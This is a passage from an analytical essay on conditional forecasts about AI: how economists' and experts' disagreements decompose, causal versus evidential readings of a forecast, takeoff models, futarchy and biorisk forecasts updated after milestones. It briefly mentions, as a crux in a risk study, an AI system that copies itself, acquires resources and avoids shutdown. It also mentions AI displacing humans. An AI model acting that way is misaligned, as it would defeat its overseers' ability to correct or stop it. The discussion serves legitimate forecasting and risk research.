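| Disagreement about the scenario | 5.36² × 0.15² = 0.65 | 11% |

In the second row, 0.64 and 0.04 are the variances of A's and B's growth forecasts around the pooled forecast, one for each scenario. In the third row, 0.165 is the average of 0.4 × 0.6 and 0.1 × 0.9, the variances due to each person's uncertainty about which scenario will occur. In the last row, 0.15 is how far each person's probability of rapid progress is from the average of 0.25.

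Most of the total is each person's own stated uncertainty rather than disagreement between people. Differences in the chances people give to rapid progress account for more than three times as much of the disagreement as differences in their growth forecasts. A and B are the sort of people Cunningham has in mind.

The economists who took the survey were not like A and B:

| Share of variance, economists | Growth 2025–30 | Growth 2045–50 | Participation 2050 |
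|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Own uncertainty about the scenario | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about the scenario | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

For growth in 2025–30, disagreement within scenarios is about 50 times as large as disagreement about which scenario will happen. For participation in 2050 the difference is even greater, and among AI experts disagreement within scenarios makes up 61.7% of the variance. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree much more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about whether it will arrive.

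### Why the last share had to be small

The last term in the formula is a product:

disagreement about the scenario = (gap between pooled scenario forecasts)² × (variance of people's scenario probabilities)

If a group expects rapid progress to change growth only a little, the gap is small. Because the term depends on the square of the gap, it will be tiny even if people disagree strongly about AI. In the example, the gap is 5.36 points and A and B's disagreement about AI contributes 0.65 to the variance. If the gap were one point and they still gave rapid progress chances of 40% and 10%, their disagreement would contribute 0.02.

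The economists' figures imply a gap of about one point for growth in 2025–30. With a gap that size, even the greatest possible disagreement about the chance of rapid progress could not have reversed the result. The most divided group with the same average would have 14% of economists certain of rapid progress and the rest certain that it won't happen. The last two rows of the table would then merge, because nobody would have any doubt about the scenario. Disagreement about the scenario would rise to about 5% of the variance, still less than a third of the 16.1% from disagreement within scenarios. The same limit applies to every group and to all ten questions that the researchers analysed.

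The economists disagree about AI. A quarter of them gave slow progress a chance of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. The 0.3% means that this disagreement has little effect on their growth forecasts. For example, an economist who raised her estimate of the chance of rapid progress from 7% to 20%, and expected rapid progress to add one point to growth, would raise her overall forecast by only 0.13 points.

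This still counts against Cunningham's view, at least for these economists. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median economist forecast growth of 3.5% for 2045–50. If everyone agreed that very capable AI would bring explosive growth, the gap between scenarios would be huge. Someone who expects 15% growth in the same scenario disagrees with the median economist about more than timelines, unless the two have different AI in mind.

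### What else counts as disagreement about effects

The 16.1% is a poor measure of disagreement about AI's effects, because it reflects every reason why two people might forecast different growth in the same scenario. Suppose one economist forecasts 1% growth without rapid progress and 2% with it, while another forecasts 3% and 4%. Both expect rapid progress to add one percentage point. Their forecasts differ because of ageing, immigration, trade or something else, yet the formula counts that difference as disagreement within scenarios.

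Much of the disagreement in the survey may be of this kind. Of the 16.1%, only 5.6 points come from the rapid scenario, and the other 10.5 come from the combined slow and moderate scenario. For participation in 2050, the combined scenario accounts for 32.2 of the 39.7 points. It contributes more partly because economists think it much more likely. After allowing for that, they disagree more about growth in a world with very capable AI. Their forecasts for 2025–30 are nearly twice as spread out after rapid progress as otherwise, with standard deviations of about 0.9 and 0.5 points. But for participation in 2050 the standard deviations are about 4.9 and 4.1 points, which suggests that most of that disagreement would exist whichever scenario came true.

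A better measure would subtract each person's forecast for slow progress from their forecast for rapid progress, then look at how much this difference varies from person to person. The survey collected the medians needed for this calculation.

Combining slow and moderate progress also hides much of the disagreement about AI. Two economists might both give rapid progress a 10% chance and accept the survey's median growth forecasts of 2.0% for slow progress and 2.6% for moderate. If one gives slow progress 60% and moderate 30%, and the other gives them 20% and 70%, their forecasts for the combined scenario are 2.2% and about 2.5%. They disagree only about AI, but the formula counts the difference as disagreement about growth. If economists were evenly split between these two views, this alone would make up about 0.7% of the variance, which is more than twice what the formula attributes to disagreement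 about AI but still small beside 16.1%.

Differences in how people interpret "rapid" could matter more. Forecasters can assume different mixtures of the abilities in that scenario, and the scenario has no upper limit. Someone who thinks AI will barely meet the rapid description by the end of 2030 and someone who expects AI to pass it in 2027 are both forecasting growth after rapid progress, but the second is assuming three more years of improvement. Suppose both think each further step in capability adds half a percentage point to growth. If one expects AI to end up one step beyond the threshold and the other expects ten, their conditional forecasts will differ by 4.5 points because of their different timelines, even though they agree about the economics.

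Karger and colleagues acknowledge that both problems would weaken the contrast with Cunningham, but they think the effect was limited because people who departed from the scenario text mostly did so in the same way. The result on growth in 2025–30 would reverse only if about half of the disagreement within scenarios were really disagreement about AI. That seems unlikely, because those years end before the scenario's date. It is more plausible for 2050, because by then small differences in what people imagined for 2030 could have grown very large.

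### Do believers and doubters imagine the same thing?

If people with short timelines read more into the rapid scenario, they should forecast bigger effects from it. As one check on this, the researchers split the survey's respondents into those who gave rapid progress a higher chance than their group's median and those who didn't.

| Economists' median growth forecasts | Doubt rapid progress | Expect it more |
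|---|---|---|
| 2025–30, unconditional | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| 2025–30, after rapid progress | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| 2045–50, unconditional | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| 2045–50, after rapid progress | 3.3% | 4.0% |

For 2025–30, the doubters forecast slightly more growth after rapid progress than the believers did. This is good evidence that short timelines didn't lead economists to imagine more powerful AI, at least over that period. Conditioning also worked as its supporters hope, since the two groups differ in their overall forecasts but nearly agree once they assume the same scenario.

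In the later forecasts, though, the economists who were believers expected growth of 4.0% after rapid progress and the doubters expected 3.3%, a larger gap than in their unconditional forecasts. The believers may have expected AI to have larger economic effects, or they may have thought that AI would keep improving quickly after 2030, which is a belief about timing. The difference could also be due to chance, because the groups contained only 28 and 36 economists and their answers overlapped a great deal. Among AI experts, the doubters expected higher growth than the believers, at 5.4% compared with 5.0%.

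The check can't detect every misunderstanding. If half the doubters and half the believers imagined AI without capable robots, the two groups' medians could still match, even though each group was split over what the scenario meant.

### The people who weren't in the survey

The public debate Cunningham was writing about includes people who expect AI to transform the economy within a few years. The survey may have missed the most extreme of them, and the calculation by Karger and colleagues reduced the influence of the extreme forecasts it did include. To stop a few forecasts from dominating the variance, they counted any growth above 10% as 10% and any participation rate below 45% as 45%. A quarter of the AI experts gave a median of at least 10% for growth in 2045–50 after rapid progress, so the cap removed much of the difference between those experts' forecasts. Excluding forecasters who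 failed the variance test may also have removed people who expected enormous effects from an unlikely scenario.

Including such people could change the answer. Imagine an AI researcher who gives rapid progress an 80% chance and thinks it would bring 15% growth, and an economist who gives it a 10% chance and thinks it would bring 3.5%. Both expect 2.5% growth without rapid progress, so their overall forecasts are 12.5% and 2.6%. With only these two people in the pool, disagreement about how likely rapid progress is contributes 15.4 to the variance and disagreement about growth within each scenario contributes 5.9, so the formula now supports Cunningham's view.

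But the gap between their forecasts depends on their disagreements about both timing and effects. The economist's forecast would rise from 2.6% to 3.3% if she adopted only the researcher's timeline, and to 3.75% if she adopted only the researcher's view of the effects. Either way, most of the gap would remain. The researcher's forecast would fall almost to the economist's if she gave up either belief. She expects explosive growth only because she thinks both that rapid progress is likely and that it would have enormous effects. Because these beliefs multiply each other's effect on the forecast, there is no single correct way to divide the gap between them, so Cunningham, and Karger and colleagues, could both be right about the people they studied.

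### The same question about catastrophe

By contrast, the organisers of a project on the risk of catastrophe chose participants because they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people sceptical of the danger from AI and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all specialists, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

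Participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Over that time, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of this small change came from outside events. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited the greater attention that policymakers and the public had started paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

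Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The participants then looked for cruxes, mostly questions that would be resolved by 2030 and might bring the groups together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find an AI system that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but would take a real demonstration seriously. The concerned group would be reassured if several more years of progress produced no such system.

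For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, both widely debated, were not strong cruxes. A question about whether a participant's own peers would change their minds was highly informative for both groups, but the answer would not show what had persuaded those peers.

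A crux can matter a great deal to both sides without bringing them any closer on average. Rosenberg and colleagues give figures for a fairly informative question. A concerned person who starts at 25% thinks the event has a 20% chance, and would move to 6.2% if it happened and 29.7% if it didn't. A sceptic who starts at 1% also gives her event a 20% chance, and would move to 3.4% or 0.4%. If both were thinking of the same event, the gap between them would fall from 24 points to 2.8 if it happened and grow to 29.3 if it didn't. The average gap, 0.2 × 2.8 + 0.8 × 29.3, is 24 points, the same as at the start.

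This follows from the law of total probability. If two coherent people agree on how likely an event is, and the same person stays more worried whether or not it happens, the expected gap between them after they learn the outcome equals the current gap. The gap can be expected to narrow only if they assign the event different probabilities. The small effect of the best crux therefore fits the study's conclusion that different expectations for the years to 2030 explain little of the disagreement about 2100.

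### Timing can return after the milestone

Expectations about the arrival of powerful AI explain little of the disagreement either. The sceptics gave a median chance of 90%, and the concerned group 88%, that AI will exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. Even if catastrophe were impossible without such AI, assuming its arrival would raise the sceptics' estimate of catastrophe only to about 0.13% and the concerned group's to about 23%. By this test, the groups disagree almost entirely about consequences.

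The concerned and sceptical groups disagreed widely about timing. Rosenberg and colleagues asked them when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes within the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low well-being. These outcomes are broader than the existential catastrophe in the main question, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the answers to it. Still, the sceptics were far from confident that advanced AI would turn out well, and mostly expected the worst outcomes to take much longer.

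Some of the less concerned forecasters expected a long tail of tasks to still require people, and thought AI would need strong physical abilities before it could do severe harm. They started from the belief that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from cases where less intelligent species died out after a more intelligent one arrived, as large mammals did on most continents after humans came. They thought the danger would begin as soon as AI was much more capable than people.

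Whether the groups disagree about timing or consequences depends on the milestone. They agree about when AI will beat humans at most cognitive work but disagree about what follows. Their forecasts of when AI will have displaced humans differ by four centuries, though they might agree much more about what follows that milestone. A conditional forecast removes disagreement about when AI will reach the stated milestone, but not about how long the later steps will take, and this remaining disagreement looks like disagreement about consequences.

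Conditioning also had mixed results in METR's pilot. The groups nearly agreed on how likely a threefold acceleration would be if AI had specified capabilities, but they disagreed on how likely extreme events would be if that acceleration occurred.

Conditioning therefore separates the two disagreements best when the condition sets both a lower and an upper limit on AI's capabilities, and when the outcome comes soon enough that later progress can't matter much. For outcomes decades away, researchers would also have to specify what happens to AI after the milestone, for example that it stays at the same level until 2050. Few people expect that, and forecasts for such a world would be less useful for planning. Researchers could instead move the milestone closer to the outcome. Sceptics and concerned participants might then give similar forecasts, for example for a world in which AI already has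 as much power over people as people had over other species, but most of what they disagree about would already have happened by that point.

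## Does a conditional forecast say what the milestone would cause?

Even when everyone pictures the same milestone, the difference between expected growth with it and without it may not be the milestone's effect. Someone who learns that AI has reached the milestone also learns about whatever helped it get there, such as heavy investment, which may itself affect growth. Bringing the milestone about would change only what follows from it. A conditional forecast can be read evidentially, as what to expect after learning that the condition holds, or causally, as what would happen if somebody made it hold. Ordinary conditional probabilities support only the evidential reading.

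### A milestone with no effect

Suppose there is a 50% chance of an investment boom. AI has a 60% chance of reaching the milestone in a boom and a 10% chance without one. The economy grows by 4% a year in a boom and by 2% without one, whether or not AI reaches the milestone, so the milestone has no effect on growth.

The probability that there is a boom and AI reaches the milestone is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The probability that AI reaches it without a boom is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. If AI reaches the milestone, the chance that there was a boom is therefore 0.30/(0.30 + 0.05), or about 86%.

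| | Chance of a boom | Expected growth |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches the milestone | 86% | 3.7% |
| AI doesn't reach it | 31% | 2.6% |
| Someone brings the milestone about, boom or no boom | 50% | 3.0% |

The conditional forecasts differ by 1.1 points, although the milestone does nothing. The two readings use different weights for the boom. If Y is growth, M is the milestone and B is whether there is a boom, then

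E[Y | M] = Σ P(B | M) × E[Y | M, B]

E[Y | do(M)] = Σ P(B) × E[Y | M, B]

where do(M) is the statistician's notation for bringing M about. The second formula works only if the boom is the only thing that influences both AI and growth.

Both answers are useful. A finance ministry that sees AI reach the milestone, and knows nothing else about the economy, should expect growth of 3.7%. A government considering paying a laboratory to reach the milestone should expect growth of 3% whether or not it pays.

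Karger and colleagues compare their rapid and slow scenarios to estimate how many jobs AI would eliminate. They warn in a footnote that the difference between the two is not "a cleanly identified causal effect of AI capabilities alone". For example, a war that cut off the supply of chips would slow AI and could also change how many Americans work.

Their growth forecasts for 2025–29 are even harder to interpret causally. That period ends before the date the scenarios describe, yet economists' median forecast was 0.8 points higher under rapid progress than unconditionally. Because the AI in the scenario wouldn't exist yet, the difference must come from the weaker AI of the preceding years or from conditions that help both AI and the economy. For instance, spending on new data centres adds to GDP while firms are building them, however useful the AI turns out to be.

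### What an early date reveals

A date makes the condition more informative. If human-level AI arrives by 2030, it was probably easier to build than many people thought. Companies probably invested heavily, progress was probably already fast in the late 2020s, and no war or government stopped it. These circumstances also affect what is likely to happen next.

Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, explains why difficulty matters. He measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. If the second kind of AI is fairly easy to build, it can't be very much harder to build than the first, so the takeoff is likely to be short. His estimates, which he calls far from robust, depend on how much computation it would take to train human-level AI with the algorithms of 2020:

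| Davidson's median requirement | Takeoff under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁶ operations (his own view) | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| 10³¹ operations | 40% | 70% | 90% |

Adding a date to the condition can change the forecast. Suppose the two rows describe a hard world and an easy world, and a forecaster thinks them equally likely. She gives human-level AI a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 in the easy world and a 5% chance in the hard one, and expects it to arrive eventually in both. If it arrives by 2030, there is a 92% chance that she is in the easy world and a 68% chance that takeoff will last less than three years. The chance of such a short takeoff is 56% if human-level AI arrives later, and 60% if the condition gives no date.

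That 60% is an average over arrival dates, weighted by her own timeline. A second forecaster might agree with her about both the early and the late case, but give arrival by 2030 a 90% chance where she gives it 32.5%. His answer to the undated question would be 67%. Their conditional forecasts would then differ only because they disagree about timing. Including the date in the question removes that source of disagreement, but each forecaster then has to work out why AI came so early, and they may reach different conclusions.

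If the outcome has a deadline, the answers can also differ simply because AI that arrives earlier has more time to cause it. Human-level AI that arrives in 2030 has 70 years to cause a catastrophe by 2100, while AI that arrives in 2090 has ten.

### Does early AI mean a fast takeoff?

Another argument, besides the one from difficulty, concerns limits on computing power, which Davidson thinks are more likely to slow a takeoff that starts late. Much recent progress has come from using a larger share of the world's chips to train AI, which can't go on forever, and chips may also get harder to improve. If AI arrives early, companies may still be able to increase its computing power quickly. They have been increasing it faster than he assumed. According to *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, his model originally predicted AI that could automate the whole economy around 2040. With newer data,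 including inputs to AI that grew five times as fast as the model had estimated, the date moves to about 2030.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued the opposite in 2023. *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* quotes him as writing that shorter timelines would probably make takeoff slower, because there would be "less of a compute overhang". An overhang is computing power that already exists when someone works out how to build advanced AI. With a larger overhang, developers can run more copies of the new system at once and improve it faster.

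Readers disagreed about what Altman meant. One thought that very short timelines would leave a large overhang, because companies would not yet be using nearly as much computing power as they could. Another thought he meant a pause. If researchers stopped for ten years while chips kept improving, the first advanced system might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. Human-level AI could also arrive on the same date without a pause, if researchers worked on it for all ten years and found it hard, but then companies would have used the extra computing power as it arrived. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* objects that OpenAI has itself been adding to the supply of computing power. Its deals in 2025 were worth up to $1.5 trillion.

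Altman and Davidson can both be right, because hurrying to build AI doesn't make it any easier to build. Davidson's main argument is the evidential argument that if AI arrives early, it was probably easy to build, and takeoff will probably be fast. Altman makes a causal argument that if companies hurry, they will have fewer chips when they succeed, so takeoff will be slower.

Davidson also finds that the correlation reverses if the difficulty of human-level AI stays fixed. In a slow takeoff, AI that can help with research arrives long before human-level AI, so it has more time to speed up the remaining work. In his model, shortening takeoff by two years delays human-level AI by three years.

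In a newer model, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), early arrival tends to go with fast takeoff. The model simulates AI progress many times with different guesses about unknown quantities, and tracks how much AI speeds up AI research. In the fastest takeoffs, each doubling of that speed-up takes at most about 70% as long as the one before, counting only AI's improving judgment about which experiments to run. Such takeoffs occur in 17% of all simulations, but in 35% of those in which AI surpasses the best human programmers in 2027. It follows that a simulation with such a fast takeoff is about twice as likely as an average one to reach that milestone in 2027.

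Part of the correlation arises because some quantities in the model make automation more powerful both before and after the milestone. Another part comes from the modellers' assumption that AI that improves quickly at coding will also tend to improve quickly at choosing experiments. That assumption is plausible, but the 35% partly depends on it and so isn't independent evidence for it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, isn't sure the correlation is right. He suspects that a late takeoff could be extremely fast, because companies would have built up an enormous amount of computing power by then. The first methods to succeed would probably also use it inefficiently, leaving easy improvements to make. Kokotajlo is focusing on the amount of computing power, while Davidson is focusing on how fast it grows. If AI arrives late, companies may have a much larger stock of chips than if it arrives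 early, but the stock may be growing more slowly. Which case gives the faster takeoff depends on whether research needs more chips every year or just a great many to begin with.

The size of the correlation is also uncertain. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that the AI Futures Model has 33 adjustable quantities, and that one of them can move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. This quantity determines whether the length of tasks AI can do grows faster than exponentially. If most of the uncertainty about the date comes from a quantity like this, which mainly affects when the milestone arrives, an early date is weaker evidence about what will happen afterwards.

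Anyone who thinks the dates of two milestones are correlated has to revise both forecasts together. In mid-2026 a forecaster at the AI Futures Project thought the model gave too high a probability to early arrival, and lowered the chance of automated coding by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. He then reweighted all the simulations to match his new timeline, so those in which automated coding arrived late also counted for more in his forecast of when AI would match the top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. The group also decided that its forecasts would assume development as fast as is technically feasible, so an early date is no longer evidence that governments chose not to intervene.

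In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra compares views of takeoff by supposing that AI automates all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in 2028, then considering how many years' worth of progress in physical technology each calendar year would bring. She notes that people who expect a slower takeoff probably also expect the milestone to come later. To assume 2028, they therefore have to imagine being surprised. One might conclude that AI was easier than he thought and that he may be wrong about takeoff too, while another might attribute the surprise to extra spending and keep her view of takeoff. They would give different conditional forecasts even if they had agreed about everything beforehand.

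Cotra also thinks that people with the shortest timelines often have a milder kind of AGI in mind, which makes the takeoff they expect look longer. Some of the apparent link between early arrival and slow takeoff may therefore come from people using "AGI" for different milestones.

### Can conditional markets guide decisions?

Confusing the two readings matters most when someone acts on the forecast. Robin Hanson proposed a form of government called futarchy, in which officials adopt a policy if conditional markets predict better results with it than without it. In *Conditional Markets*, he suggests similar markets for choices such as whether to move troops or dismiss a chief executive. One problem he lists is "decision selection bias", which arises when the people who decide know something the traders don't.

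Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company's directors have secret bad news. The company's shares are worth $60 if they do and $100 if they don't, and replacing the chief executive would add $5 a share in either case. The directors dismiss the chief executive 80% of the time if there is bad news and 5% of the time otherwise, so a dismissal suggests bad news. Traders who know these figures will price the shares at $73 if the chief executive goes and $98 if the chief executive stays. Shareholders who choose the option with the higher price will therefore keep the chief executive, even though a replacement would add $5 a share.

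In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, Dynomight compares conditional market prices to observational studies, in which people who take a medicine may differ in many other ways from those who don't. Dynomight repeated the argument in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* uses an imagined American election to show how a society that practised futarchy could make the wrong choice.

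Hanson replied in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that the flaw is real but fixable. One of his remedies is to let insiders trade and to announce when the decision will happen. The two prices would then be $65 and $60 if the directors' trades revealed the bad news before the decision, or $105 and $100 if the trades revealed that there was none. Either way, the difference would be the true gain of $5. This works only if the insiders trade on what they know and no more news reaches them between the last trade and the decision.

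The other remedy Hanson suggests, in *Decision Selection Bias*, is to randomly reject about 5% of the changes that a futarchy would otherwise have accepted. He reasons that occasionally rejecting a promising change does much less harm than making a change that looks bad. Because chance decides which of these changes are rejected, traders have a fair basis for predicting what happens without them.

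The company could do the same by having a lottery cancel 5% of dismissals. The share price conditional on the chief executive staying would fall only from $98 to $97.60, because nearly all the chief executives who stay would do so for the usual reasons. But traders could also price the shares on the condition that the lottery cancelled a dismissal. That price would be $68, $5 below the $73 for dismissals that go ahead. This comparison is fair because the directors wanted a dismissal in both cases.

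The lottery would cancel a dismissal only 1% of the time, so traders would get their money back in the other 99% and have little reason to do careful research. Cancelling more dismissals would give them more reason, but the company would keep more chief executives it ought to replace. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* objects more fundamentally that randomisation recovers the effect only by making decisions independent of prices, so the most informative cases are the ones in which nobody follows the market.

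None of these remedies helps much with an AI milestone. Nobody can choose at random whether the world gets human-level AI, the way a government could choose which towns get a retraining programme. Even if a market on growth after human-level AI gave perfect conditional probabilities, its prices would still reflect everything traders would infer from AI's arrival.

### Asking for the effect directly

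Researchers can instead ask forecasters to do the causal reasoning themselves. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, a guide to the company's forecasting software, separates the two kinds of question. One is about an outcome with and without a condition. The other is about the outcome of each option in a choice the user controls, forecast "under explicit intervention assumptions". The guide advises that if the forecasts with and without a condition are nearly identical, the condition has no bearing on the outcome. That is sound on the evidential reading, but the condition can still affect the outcome. If the boom example were reversed, so that the milestone had a 10% chance in a boom and 60% otherwise, and the milestone really did add 1.1 points to growth, expected growth would be about 3.4% with or without it.

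In their policy questions, Karger and colleagues asked forecasters to estimate directly how much each of six measures would change GDP and labour force participation. This is fairly natural for a policy, because it is easy to imagine Congress passing or rejecting the same bill on the same day. The obvious wording for a milestone, "By how much would human-level AI in 2030 change growth over the next five years, all else equal?", is flawed because all else can't stay equal. Human-level AI would itself attract investment, and a forecaster who holds investment fixed leaves out one of the main ways AI could raise growth.

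A better question would hold things equal only up to the milestone. Forecasters could imagine two worlds that are identical until January 2030, when a laboratory in one of them makes a lucky discovery and builds human-level AI. The milestone then doesn't depend on earlier investment, but investment can still respond to it. However, the discovery might come in a world with too few data centres to make much use of it. Suppose the milestone would add 3 points to growth in a boom and 0.5 points otherwise. If a boom has a 50% chance, the average effect is 1.75 points. But AI is more likely to reach the milestone in a boom, so the average across only the worlds where it does is higher, at 2.6 points. A question about the effect has to specify which average forecasters should estimate.

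It also has to specify how the milestone comes about. Companies could reach human-level AI two years sooner by spending more, by skipping safety tests or by finding a better algorithm, and each would lead to different outcomes.

Another approach is to name the common causes and ask about them separately. In the boom example, researchers would ask for growth with and without the milestone, first in a boom and then without one. The forecasts would be 4% in a boom and 2% otherwise, whether or not the milestone is reached, which would show that the milestone does not affect growth. But this approach deals only with the causes that researchers think of, and covering every combination of ten yes/no causes, with and without the milestone, would require 2,048 forecasts.

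Even if the question is well worded, nobody can score the answer in the usual way. Suppose a forecaster predicts that human-level AI would add two percentage points to growth, and the economy then grows by 5%. She was right only if it would have grown by 3% without human-level AI, and nobody can observe that.

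## What happens to the forecasts when a milestone is reached?

Once AI reaches a milestone, though, researchers can check whether forecasters now believe what they said they would believe. Suppose someone puts the chance of an event at 10%, and at 30% if AI passes a certain test. On the day AI passes it, her forecast should become 30%. With Y for the event and M for the milestone,

P_new(Y) = P_old(Y | M)

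Researchers can make this check long before they know whether Y happens, so a forecast about 2100 can pass or fail it in 2027.

The rule assumes that the forecaster has learned only that M happened, but in practice she also learns how it happened. Suppose she thinks an AI system that passes a test of laboratory knowledge has an 80% chance of being useful in real laboratories and a 20% chance of being good only at tests. She puts the risk of a disaster at 1.8% in the first case and 0.3% in the second, so her conditional forecast is 0.8 × 1.8% + 0.2 × 0.3% = 1.5%. If an AI system passes but turns out to be good only at tests, she should lower her forecast to 0.3%, and the change doesn't mean she made a mistake.

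Anyone who fails to move can offer an excuse like this, so one failure proves little. But a coherent forecaster can't expect the other news to push her one way. Averaged over everything she might learn along with the milestone, her new forecast has to equal the old conditional one:

E[P_new(Y) | M] = P_old(Y | M)

If the forecasts people make after a milestone is reached are repeatedly lower than their earlier conditional forecasts, something is wrong with either the earlier forecasts or the later ones. The earlier forecasts may be too high because being surveyed about a dozen alarming capabilities encourages people to treat each one as important, or because they imagined a more impressive achievement than the condition described. The later forecasts may be too low because people haven't heard that the milestone was reached, or because they stop being impressed by anything AI has already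 done.

Researchers also need to choose the right earlier forecast for comparison. If the forecaster first gave the milestone a 20% chance, and expected a 5% chance of the event without it, her forecast for the event should already be 27.5% by the time she is 90% sure the milestone will be reached. If researchers compared only her forecasts from just before and just after the milestone, they would see a rise of only 2.5 points, to 30%.

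### Biological risk

AI reached one of the surveyed milestones almost immediately. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or about one such epidemic every 330 years.

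In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the participants then considered thirteen AI capabilities. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting experiments. The median expert estimated that if AI could do this in early 2026, the risk of an epidemic in 2028 would be 1.5%, or one epidemic in 67 years. The superforecasters' answers were similar.

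Experts expected safeguards to reverse most of the increase in risk. If AI gave half of non-experts a dangerous laboratory ability, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That forecast fell to 0.4% if AI companies also kept their models proprietary and hard to misuse, and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey. The institute thinks AI has probably also reached another of the thirteen capabilities, strong performance on long-form questions about biological risk. NTI, a security organisation, has since reported that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic outperform experts on the virology test within the experts' own specialities.

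Someone who forecast 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI reached the milestone could consistently give the milestone at most a 20% chance (0.3/1.5), so they should have been surprised when AI reached it. Their forecast should now be about 1.5%, five times the old one, unless other news has changed it. The milestone's early arrival doesn't justify staying at 0.3%, because the 1.5% forecast already assumed an early date.

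The institute doesn't report asking the same 68 people again, but it asked a different group a very similar question at least four months after o3's result. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The group's median forecast for 2028 was 0.3%, the same as the median expert's forecast before the milestone. The new question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, which should have raised the forecast slightly.

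The forecast seems not to have moved, but the samples differ and opinions vary enormously. The middle half of the new group's answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200, so replacing a few people could shift the median a lot. Still, at least three-quarters of the group gave a lower figure than the 1.5% that the median expert had predicted. Yet the group expected AI to more than double the share of beginners who could complete a set of laboratory tasks. Either they saw a weaker link between such help and an epidemic than the earlier experts had, or the earlier experts had overstated what a high test score would mean.

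The new survey was part of a better test because most of its respondents answered twice. In a randomised trial, 153 beginners had eight weeks to do the laboratory tasks, some with AI and the internet and others with only the internet. The median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet-only group to succeed. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

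Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, this time knowing the trial's result. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That is a small change for such a surprising result, but a reasonable one if they expected the AI of 2028 to be much more useful than the models in the trial. They had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so the trial can't account for the whole change.

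Parry and colleagues also asked respondents to forecast the risk if the trial were repeated in 2026 with newer models. The median forecast was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. Nobody has repeated the trial yet. If someone does, the institute can ask the same people for new forecasts and compare them with these figures.

### Faster AI research

METR's pilot asked how likely AI progress was to triple in pace before 2029 if AI could do various kinds of research by 2027. Two of its three research conditions are still unmet or impossible to judge:

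| Condition | What forecasters expected to follow | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats human experts at day-long research tasks | Little change in the chance of a threefold acceleration | Almost certainly met |
| AI beats human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects | 20.5% chance of the acceleration (experts), 18% (superforecasters) | No published test shows this |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | More than 50% (experts), much less for some superforecasters | Can't be judged as worded |
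| AI progress triples in pace | A higher chance of extreme events | Not shown, and possible until the end of 2028 |

The day-long condition required a score of 1.4 on RE-Bench, roughly the average of the best human scores, so strictly only a RE-Bench result can show whether it has been met. But AI now does well on longer tasks of a similar kind. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model or the expert chose the experiments, and an AI coding agent ran them. The best expert on each problem needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). A run by the model cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

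*TasteVal* doesn't meet the month-long condition. Each run lasted at most five days and used at most 40 hours of computing on one chip. The problems were also fixed in advance and gave quick feedback, whereas a researcher on a month-long project often has to choose a problem worth solving and may wait weeks to learn whether she chose well.

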